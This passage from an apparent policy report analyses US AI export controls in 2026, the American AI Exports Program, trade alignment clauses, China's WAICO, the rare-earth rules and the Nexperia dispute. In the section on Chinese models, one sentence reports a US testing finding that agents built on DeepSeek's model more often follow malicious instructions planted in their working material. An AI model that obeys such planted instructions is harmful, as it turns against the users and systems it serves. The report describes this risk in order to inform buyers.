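On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company dropped the case once access returned. Speaking for the company, its lawyer Diana Shutzer said that without clear rules every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to a notice from her firm, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge has ruled that Commerce lacks this power, so the department could send a similar letter again.

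Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted technology. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Opponents of the June order took the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have the authority, though the order's supporters can say the bill only clarifies the law. The bill is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, noted that it could also affect how BIS treats access to AI models.

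The Senate version went to the banking committee in December 2025. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks' website, listed three AI measures likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, but not this one.

BIS issued a remote-access rule in November, but it covers chips and servers. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the same rule deleted the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the control list. The United States thus ended the year with less written law on exporting models than it had in June, and with an untested precedent for blocking such exports by letter. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish the technical features that concern it, using a category for newly controlled technology. Foreign ministries could then at least tell which models they might lose access to.

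### Approved partners first

The more lasting change may be in how companies release their models. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became available again to approved organisations, OpenAI said it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. The government issued no export order this time. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government, and OpenAI described its limited release as part of working out that system.

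A queue like this could sort countries by trust without anyone publishing a list of untrusted countries or refusing any of them access. The company shows officials a new model and proposes its first users. American operators of power grids and banks go first, organisations in close allies follow, and everyone else waits. In a hypothetical case where a leading company releases a model every 16 weeks, allies wait four weeks for it and other countries wait twelve, allies would have the best model three-quarters of the time and the others only a quarter.

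Delayed access to a frontier model would hardly matter for writing emails, but it could matter a great deal in cybersecurity. A bank with early access can look for holes in its own systems before attackers get the same model. Banks in the last countries to get access would have no such head start, because attackers would get the model on the same day.

Mythos 5 went through part of such a sequence. The first exemptions went to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones, even though the licence requirement had ended that day. Washington evidently kept some influence over who could use the model after its legal order ended. The exemption depended more on users' employers than on their nationality, so a French engineer at an approved American utility could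 use Mythos 5 while an American at a French utility could not.

It is much less clear whether Washington has since used access to reward or punish governments. From July to December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a government getting a frontier model because it joined Pax Silica, or losing one because it dealt with China. Companies seldom name all their early users and BIS does not publish its letters, so a quiet refusal could easily go unnoticed. Washington could use staged release to pressure third countries, but there is no proof so far that it has. Beijing is weighing limits on foreign access to its own best models and could adopt a similar staged release.

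### What other governments did

The best-documented official reaction came from the European Commission. Within two days it was studying what the order meant for European users, and it warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 15 June that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (China Daily, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. She was asking for Europe's access to be restored, and she called for more cooperation on powerful models.

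Politicians outside the Commission were angrier. Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who disagree on most other issues, all called for Europe to have its own AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). The pan-European party Volt made a similar appeal and pointed out that foreign providers supply roughly 70 percent of the EU's cloud infrastructure. None of these statements committed a government to spending money or changing suppliers.

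The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter (Jones Day, *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets*, 2026), so the order did not prompt it. The package is a set of proposals on chips, cloud services, AI and data centres, meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* argues, I think correctly, that the cut-off reinforced an existing European view of the United States as an unreliable supplier. That could help the package pass the European Parliament, where it was already headed.

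Yet the EU, Germany and other European governments joined Pax Silica that same month, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). Officials had probably prepared to join well before 12 June, so the decisions are weak evidence of what each government thought of the order. But they suggest that the order was not enough to make those governments back out.

No government is publicly known to have cancelled an American AI contract or paid for a domestic model because of the June order. This may be partly because foreign users lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built anything important on it, and users could go back to Anthropic's older models. An 18-day wait would do far more harm to a ministry that had spent a year building its tax system around a model.

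## Export packages and trade agreements that exclude Chinese technology

In June 2026, the Commerce Department was keeping foreigners from using two American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while collecting proposals for selling American AI abroad. Applications to its American AI Exports Program closed on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the last of those restrictions. The programme promotes *full-stack export packages*, bundles of AI hardware, data systems, models, security and applications that a foreign government or company can buy together. Trump ordered the programme's creation in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. By November 2026, Commerce had renamed it the American SI Exports Program, short for "super intelligence".

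### What goes into a package

The International Trade Administration, the branch of the Commerce Department that helps American companies sell abroad, set out the programme's rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). One stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

A consortium of companies applies with a package that covers five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines and labelling, models, cybersecurity, and applications for a field such as health or farming. The consortium has to name a target market but doesn't need a buyer. If the Commerce Department approves the package, it goes on a menu that American officials show to possible customers.

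Each consortium must be led by an American company, called the anchor member. American subsidiaries of foreign companies do not qualify, so Samsung's American subsidiary could join a consortium but not lead one. The company that provides the largest share of each layer by value must also be a member, so a consortium can't leave a main supplier off its application.

Commerce also wants the hardware to be mostly American, and presumes that a package qualifies if manufacturing in the United States accounts for at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. The target is hard to meet because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan and South Korean companies make much of the memory. But the department asks only for "reasonable efforts" and can approve a package that falls short.

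The rules on models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model from a friendly country can also qualify if an American-owned company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. A consortium could therefore offer an open-weight model from the French company Mistral if an American-owned company did that work.

### How the rules exclude Chinese companies

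The American AI Exports Program excludes companies from "countries of concern", which Congress listed in the defence law for 2026. They are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The law firm Simpson Thacher says in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) that China is the main target in practice, and calls the exclusion of Chinese companies and technology "near total".

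| Layer | Chinese companies and technology |
|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud services | Allowed from outside suppliers, if the consortium discloses them |
| Data pipelines and labelling | Excluded |
| Models | Excluded, including open-weight models |
| Cybersecurity | Excluded |
| Applications | Excluded |

A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, or if Chinese owners hold a majority of it. Chinese companies cannot be consortium members, subcontractors or local partners in the buyer's country. An Indonesian software company could therefore take part with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder but not with a 60 percent one.

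Hardware is the one gap in the exclusion of Chinese technology. Chinese companies make many of the optical parts that link AI servers, and a complete ban might have left few packages that could be built. The consortium must list these products, so officials can object to a particular one. But a Chinese supplier can be acceptable while a Chinese subcontractor never is, and the rules do not define the difference between them.

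The exclusion also covers open-weight models. If an American company downloaded Alibaba's model, checked it, and ran it on American servers with no connection to China, a package containing it would still be ineligible because Chinese engineers developed the model. The rules are less clear when an American company builds a new model on top of Alibaba's. The new model would be American-owned but partly Chinese in origin, so Commerce would presumably have to decide case by case.

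Commerce can waive the requirements for American content and ownership for what it calls National Champion Enterprises, foreign companies that provide the models, or the largest share of the hardware, in a package for their own country. Commerce cannot use this exception to admit a Chinese company. A consortium could sell France a package based on Mistral's own service, for example, but could not sell the same package to Senegal.

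### A hypothetical sale to Indonesia

Suppose an American cloud company wants to sell Indonesia's health ministry a system that reads X-rays and drafts patient records. It becomes the export package's anchor member and recruits Nvidia, an American model developer and an American security company. An Indian company provides the medical software. The engineers find that one of Alibaba's models writes better Indonesian than any other model in their price range, but they have to leave it out. They also have to drop an experienced local installer because its majority owner is Chinese.

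So far, the exclusivity has restricted only the sellers, who have given up a model, a contractor and perhaps some quality before the buying ministry has heard of them.

Commerce then decides whether the package is in the national interest. It favours markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, so an application that describes a rival bid from Huawei would be stronger than one for a market that American companies already dominate. If Commerce approves, an American trade official in Jakarta can introduce the sellers to the ministry.

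Approved sellers can also get help with financing and export licences. Officials refer them to federal lenders, which still apply their own standards. BIS can move their export applications up the queue. This is useful because the department has reportedly had large backlogs and lost many staff, according to Simpson Thacher, but the benefit will be smaller if many consortia get priority. The International Trade Administration guarantees none of this help, and it keeps the right to support a competing American bid.

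Under the November chip rule, the ministry will probably get its system sooner if it rents computing power from the American cloud company than if it buys its own chips. But renting would let that company switch the system off.

The programme does not require the ministry to give up Chinese technology. The ministry could buy the package for 50 hospitals and let Huawei equip another 50. It could also run Alibaba's model on its own servers alongside the package. Any limits would have to come from elsewhere, such as the sales contract, the terms of a loan or the conditions of a chip licence. After a few years, switching might also become difficult, because doctors would be used to the American software and moving the records would be expensive.

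### Results by December 2026

Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work. Companies are interested, but applying costs them little compared with building a data centre, and it might get them licences faster.

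Commerce approved the first 33 consortia on 16 November. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, but even companies that applied on the last day waited about two months longer than planned. Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake and Salesforce. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Salesforce's package combines its own cloud service with its own and other companies' models.

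By early December no consortium had publicly announced a sale or federal loan resulting from the programme. This is only weak evidence of failure, since the first 33 had been on offer for less than three weeks. A second route, opened on 30 November, lets companies with a particular deal in view supply only the layers the customer wants. This will probably suit more buyers, because a ministry that wants medical software and already has a data centre has no reason to buy another.

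Washington meanwhile kept making its largest deals directly with governments. On 23 November it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The security conditions cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, much as in the earlier Gulf deals. The department did not mention the exports programme in its announcement.

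In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil warned that the exports programme could end up approving deals that companies would pursue without it. Qatar, for example, is rich and would have bought American chips anyway. They wanted Washington to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead. The number of approved packages does not show whether the Commerce Department has done so. A sale in a country where a Chinese company was about to win the contract would be better evidence.

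### Warning buyers about Chinese models

By then, the State Department was already making the case against Chinese models to foreign governments. In a cable dated 24 April 2026, it told American diplomats around the world to raise concerns about the "extraction and distillation of US AI models", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The cable named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Diplomats were to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach".

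The department's argument about theft concerns a harm that falls mainly on American companies. A Kenyan bank that downloads a free model may not care who paid to develop it. The department's other argument, about quality and safety, may matter more to such a buyer. According to the cable, distilled models seem to match the originals on selected tests but fall short of their full performance, and the copying campaigns remove security measures and the mechanisms that keep the originals ideologically neutral.

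Buyers can partly check the second argument by testing a model on their own work. Even if the claim about performance is true in general, it may not matter to them. A model that does worse than Anthropic's on hard research problems could still sort customs forms well, and it would be much cheaper. Missing security measures are a stronger reason for caution, particularly for governments that would let the model act on their systems.

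China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "groundless". DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained its V3 model on data from the web and had not intentionally used material generated by OpenAI.

In the passages that Reuters quoted, the State Department did not tell diplomats to ask for a ban on Chinese models. Many Western and some Asian governments had already barred their officials from using DeepSeek, mostly over data privacy, but its models were still among the most used on international platforms for open models. A warning to foreign ministries can do little to reduce that use, because programmers and companies choose most of these models without asking a ministry.

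### Alignment clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements can bind the buyer's government itself. On 26 October 2025 Trump signed agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia in Kuala Lumpur. Each cuts tariffs and other barriers to American exports, and contains *alignment clauses*, which commit the partner to follow American policy towards other countries in certain cases.

The Malaysian text, as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, opens with a general aim of "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters". The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions "complementary actions to address unfair trade policies of third parties". Both phrases sound mild, but Article 5.1 of the agreement is firmer.

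Article 5.1 applies when Washington restricts imports of a good or service from a third country, whether through a tariff, a quota or a ban, and considers the restriction relevant to its own economic or national security. Malaysia must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. If Washington banned Chinese AI servers as a security risk, for example, it could ask Malaysia to restrict them too. The article also refers to a shared security concern, so Malaysia could say that it does not share the concern about Chinese servers.

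American limits on selling chips to China are export controls, so Article 5.1 does not cover them. Malaysia separately committed to cooperate on export controls and investment security. That commitment matters more for AI at present, because US officials worry mainly about advanced chips passing through Malaysian data centres and ports.

Another clause applies if Malaysia signs a new bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Washington can then ask for consultations and, if these fail, end its agreement with Malaysia and bring back the tariff that Trump announced in April 2025. Malaysia's April rate was 24 percent, compared with the 19 percent it was paying when it signed. Cambodia accepted a similar clause and had far more to lose, because its April rate was 49 percent.

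This exclusivity demand is narrow. Malaysia's existing trade with China does not trigger it, nor does a contract with Huawei or, on a literal reading, a regional agreement. Two days after the signing, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which includes Malaysia and Cambodia, signed an upgrade of their free trade agreement in the same city. WAICO would be hard to fit under the clause because it is not a trade agreement. But the US agreement does not define America's essential interests, so a cautious trade minister might consult Washington before signing anything with Beijing that even slightly resembled a preferential deal.

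### After the Supreme Court ruling

The threat behind the clause lasted less than four months. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used to set the April 2025 rates did not authorise tariffs. Washington could still end its agreement with Malaysia, but it could no longer bring back the 24 percent tariff that was supposed to make losing the agreement painful for Malaysia.

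The ruling did not cancel the agreements. Malaysia's did not take effect on signing because it still had to go to both countries' legislatures, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *U.S., Malaysia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement* (2025). But the ruling took away much of what Malaysia had received in return. The administration used a different law to replace the old tariffs with a temporary 10 percent tariff on imports from almost everywhere, so countries that had promised nothing now faced the same basic rate as Malaysia.

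Washington then began restoring the tariff threat through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair practices. Outlook India's *Trump Administration Seeks Section 301 Loophole to Restore Tariffs* (2026) reported that this also put India's trade deal in doubt. In July 2026 the administration raised tariffs on countries it accused of tolerating forced labour in their supply chains. Australia's trade minister called the increases "completely unjustified", and Japan and China also objected, according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026).

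Malaysia received a 10 percent rate in that round, lower than its regional rivals. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) explained that this rate depended on forced-labour reforms Malaysia had promised, and that a separate investigation into excess factory capacity could still raise it. Malaysia had no similar reward for matching American restrictions on China.

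The capacity investigation ended in late November. The administration proposed duty increases of 15 to 20 percent on 14 economies, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reported that China faced the highest rates, but that Japan, India and South Korea were also on the list. All three had signed the Pax Silica Declaration. If the duties take effect, these governments will have reason to doubt that aligning with Washington on technology protects their other exports.

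Malaysia's promise to cooperate on export controls did not protect it from new chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Malaysia to the licence list in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the same rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, more licence requirements or a worse status under American export controls. This threat may be more effective than the clause in the trade agreement, because BIS can add a licence requirement by itself and Malaysian data centres need the chips.

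Washington is not publicly known to have used either alignment clause. The clauses may still have discouraged some deals with China before anyone proposed them, but such deals are hard to count.

### Whether the offer attracts or coerces

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, advised the Commerce Department on the exports programme before applications opened. IFP supports the programme but cautions that Washington wants countries to adopt American AI quickly, while the United States is still ahead, and that many buyers may see a long-term partnership on those terms as coercion. It names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among the countries with strong reasons to hedge.

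But a complete package with a loan attached can be a good offer even to a country that hedges. Many governments want AI without knowing exactly what they would use it for, and they have few engineers who could assemble a system from parts. It is convenient for them to have one supplier responsible for everything. A loan guarantee lowers the cost, and political risk insurance can bring in investors who would otherwise stay away. A government that refuses the package is no worse off than before, unlike one that refuses an exclusivity demand.

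A good package raises the value of the American partnership instead of taking away the Chinese one. In the earlier example, suppose financing and support raise that value from 10 to 12, while the Chinese partnership is still worth 6. Even if Washington later demanded exclusivity, the country would stay with the American partnership as long as it put the risk of an American cut-off below 50 percent, compared with 40 percent without the package.

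The financing may be too small to have that effect in many places. IFP estimates that the two main federal lenders have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year, which must cover roads, mines and power plants as well as AI. It compares this with the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. IFP would therefore leave the Gulf and Europe to the companies and spend the public money in places such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where Chinese competitors are stronger. BIS has since put two of those three countries on its list of those with a high risk of diversion.

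IFP also recommends smaller packages, data centres inside the buyer's country, and tools that let governments test American models themselves. It cites a data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled, as a warning against building more than customers need. These recommendations sensibly address buyers' worries about price, privacy and quality.

The packages do less to ease buyers' fear of being cut off. IFP favours cloud services partly because the American operator can revoke access if a customer misuses them. Buyers who remember June 2026 will notice that this also lets Washington cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who approves the export packages, also signed the June 2026 order, and his department licenses the chips. Commerce may see promotion and export control as separate jobs, but a foreign buyer has to deal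 with both before buying anything.

I think the programme on its own is mostly an incentive, because its exclusivity binds American sellers and leaves buyers free to use Chinese technology elsewhere. Simpson Thacher warned in April that new chip rules might require buyers to drop Chinese AI companies before they could get a licence, which could change this. The November rule did not add that condition, and data centres can still buy Chinese technology under it. If Commerce ever adds that condition, an Indonesian hospital that wants American chips will have to give up Alibaba's models.

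## What China offers and threatens

China is still the weaker AI partner for most third countries, so it gains when they deal with both powers. It could hardly tell an Indonesian hospital to give up American chips, for example, because Huawei makes too few to replace them. China offers these countries a place in a new organisation, training, free models and loans for data centres, and does not ask them to leave Pax Silica in return. It is much more demanding about minerals, where it is the stronger partner, and about Taiwan.

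### WAICO asks little of its members

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. The founding agreement, signed a year later, makes it an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, the agreement includes membership rules, an internal structure and a decision-making procedure.

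WAICO's stated aim of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" commits nobody to much, but its planned work is more specific. 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three priorities. First, WAICO is to help developing countries use AI through training and joint research. Second, it is to match countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and encourage shared open-source projects. Third, it is to support the UN's role in governing AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an organisation of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards and make sure different systems can work together.

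The matching service could bring Chinese companies a lot of business, much as Washington hopes its menu of export packages will do for American ones. Common standards could matter even more. Suppose WAICO's members agreed on a test for medical AI, based on one that Chinese products already pass. An American company could still sell to their hospitals, but it would have to pay for a second round of testing. But if common standards do help systems from different countries work together, buyers can mix them more easily.

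None of these official accounts mentions a duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. CCTV reported that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. That wording allows constraints that members consider necessary, and a permanent organisation can add duties later. American officials have some reason to worry about what WAICO might become, but they have not identified anything in it that now excludes them.

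The 29 countries that signed the agreement on 16 July included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

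Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight of them. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Vietnam sent the acting head of its Beijing embassy, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This may mean that Hanoi wanted to join without much ceremony.

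China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in a one-sentence decision on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would now push to get WAICO running (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The Russian government approved the agreement in an order published on 18 November (Sputnik, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, 2026).

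These are two approvals out of 38, and by early December nobody had publicly announced that the treaty was in force. Until it is, a country that has signed but not ratified it only has to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. When the State Department drafted its letter in August, Kazakhstan was therefore a member of WAICO only in the sense that it had signed the treaty, which no country had yet ratified.

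Xi Jinping's practical promises can start sooner. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and help for 30 countries to use Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system. Spread evenly over more than 130 developing countries, the training places come to about eight people per country per year, enough for a small government team. Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join WAICO to get some.

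### Digital sovereignty in words and in practice

China justifies all this with the doctrine of *digital sovereignty*. On 23 July 2026 it published a position paper on cyber governance and took it to a UN meeting on information technology and international security. In the paper, China says countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and have the right to choose how they develop technology, as Stanciuc reported. A government that accepts this can tell Washington that no other country may decide whose AI models it uses. The timing was good for China, because American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended only three weeks earlier.

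China was promoting national sovereignty over the internet before it began competing with the United States over AI. In 2015 Xi told an internet conference in Wuzhen that every country should be free to choose how to develop and regulate its own internet. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative asked AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt AI supply chains.

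China applies digital sovereignty strictly at home. It blocks many foreign websites, requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, and keeps out the leading American ones. This is consistent with what it tells other countries, since under the doctrine every state may decide what to let in. That right belongs to governments and not to citizens who want to use a model their government forbids, which is probably part of the doctrine's appeal to some of WAICO's members.

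China's record abroad is less consistent. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union denied it. China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 are a clearer case, because nobody disputes their content. They restrict whom companies in other countries may sell to, which is hard to reconcile with those countries' sovereignty. Beijing could answer that it was copying the American Foreign Direct Product Rule in self-defence. That may explain the rules, but South Korean and German companies would have to obey both countries' rules, even though their governments did not write the American one.

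### Ties that need no treaty

A programmer in Nairobi can start using a Chinese model without either government knowing. Most of China's reach in AI probably comes from individual choices like this, and price is a major reason for them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of a word). OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a comparable model. An office that generated ten billion tokens a year would have paid about $22,000 to DeepSeek or $600,000 to OpenAI. Prices have since fallen a lot, including at American companies, but a user who downloads an open-weight model pays its developer nothing.

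Running a downloaded model locally also addresses the most common objection to Chinese AI, that data goes to China. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025 because it stored users' data there. A hospital that runs the same model on its own servers can keep its patient records on those servers. However, the model's security weaknesses remain. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. A US agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

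A ministry that replaces American models with a Chinese one may still need Washington's permission to import the chips to run it. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, each stored as one byte, so the parameters alone take up 671 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes. Eight H200s have more than enough, but many countries need an American licence to import them. The ministry could avoid this requirement by compressing the model, choosing a smaller one or finding Chinese chips.

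Chinese chips are the weakest part of the offer. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, which would be a small order for a large American cloud company. She withdrew the statement within a day or so, amid American objections to the use of Ascend chips anywhere.

Huawei has more to offer in the rest of a data centre, including networks, storage, cooling and the engineers to install them. Kenya bought such a package in April 2019, when Huawei agreed to build a national data centre and smart-city systems at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi, for 17.5 billion shillings (then about $173 million). China financed it with a cheap loan. The deal predates the current AI boom but includes most of what Washington now wants to put in its export packages.

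The Export-Import Bank of China generally requires countries that take its cheap loans to hire Chinese contractors and buy at least half the equipment and services from China. These conditions bind the borrower for one project, much as an American package binds its sellers. Kenya remained free to buy American cloud services for everything else.

The ties that last come from maintenance. How much a country would lose if Chinese companies withdrew depends on what it has bought.

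| What the country uses | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded Chinese model | The copy it has | New versions and fixes from the developer |
| A Chinese model reached over the internet | Its own data, if it kept copies | The whole service |
| A data centre built by Huawei | The building and the installed machines | Spare parts, software updates and Huawei's engineers |

Washington can cause some of these losses too. If it cuts Huawei off from a component, Huawei's customers may wait longer for spare parts or get replacements that their security officials do not trust, as happened in Britain in 2020. Buying from Huawei therefore exposes a country to decisions in both Beijing and Washington. A downloaded model is the safest of the three, but after two years without updates it would lack information about recent laws and events, and newer models would be better at nearly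 everything.

### The rare-earth rules and their short extensions

China asks for much more when it controls the supply. On 9 October 2025 it published rules under which a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products, such as magnets, from one foreign country to another. The rules would have applied if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of a product's value. They also covered products that foreign companies made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology, even if the ore came from Australia.

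The rules singled out AI supply chains. Officials would decide case by case on exports of rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or below (which include all leading AI processors), for making advanced memory chips, and for AI research with possible military uses. They would normally refuse applications for military customers. A Japanese company's sales of materials to TSMC could have depended on an official in Beijing who knew what the chips were for.

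Licensing also gives Beijing information. Companies that applied under the narrower rare-earth controls of April 2025 complained that officials asked for details of their products and customers. This is an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. After a few thousand applications, the Chinese government would know which factories in Germany or Japan could not manage without Chinese magnets, and could use that knowledge to choose whom to pressure.

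Most of the October rules were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. In November, as part of its truce with Washington, Beijing suspended them until 10 November 2026. The April controls stayed in place. In May 2026 it was still unclear whether the truce would last beyond November. When the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, was asked about a formal extension, he said "We'll see about that", as Triolo recounted in the DigiChina forum.

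When the date came, China extended the suspension of the rules by only two months, to 10 January 2027. A German manufacturer signing a contract in December for delivery in February cannot know whether the rules will be in force by then. Washington keeps Samsung and SK Hynix in a similar position with one-year licences, but a two-month extension gives companies even less time to plan.

Third countries also had no part in the truce. The October rules would have applied to all of them, but Beijing suspended the rules in a deal with Washington and can restore them if the deal fails. A country on excellent terms with China could therefore still lose its supply because of an American tariff.

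### Nexperia

China showed in 2025 that it could put similar pressure on a single country, the Netherlands. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. Cars contain hundreds of them. Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent about 70 percent of those to China for packaging, which encloses each chip and adds its connections.

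The United States had already put Wingtech on its Entity List. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, including Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's main decisions. It said Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was running the company badly and might move its technology out of Europe. A court suspended him a week later. Court documents showed American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

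On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Carmakers had only a few weeks' stock of the company's chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. At the start of November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use from the ban. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

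The dispute continued because Nexperia's European and Chinese halves had stopped cooperating. In February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept the chief executive suspended. China had shown that it could make a European government retreat within seven weeks, using chips that were not advanced. But it had also shown European carmakers the danger of having chips packaged in China. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments respond to such dangers by paying for alternatives.

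Beijing objected to the Dutch seizure of a Chinese-owned company, as many governments would have, not to the Netherlands' AI purchases or membership of any coalition. But the Dutch had been trying to handle a problem that an American rule made worse, and China retaliated. Countries that try to satisfy both powers could easily end up in the same position.

### Warnings about deals with Washington

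In April 2025, when dozens of governments were negotiating with Trump over tariffs, China's commerce ministry warned that it would oppose any deal made "at the expense of China's interests". It promised countermeasures against any country that made one, but did not tell governments to stop negotiating.

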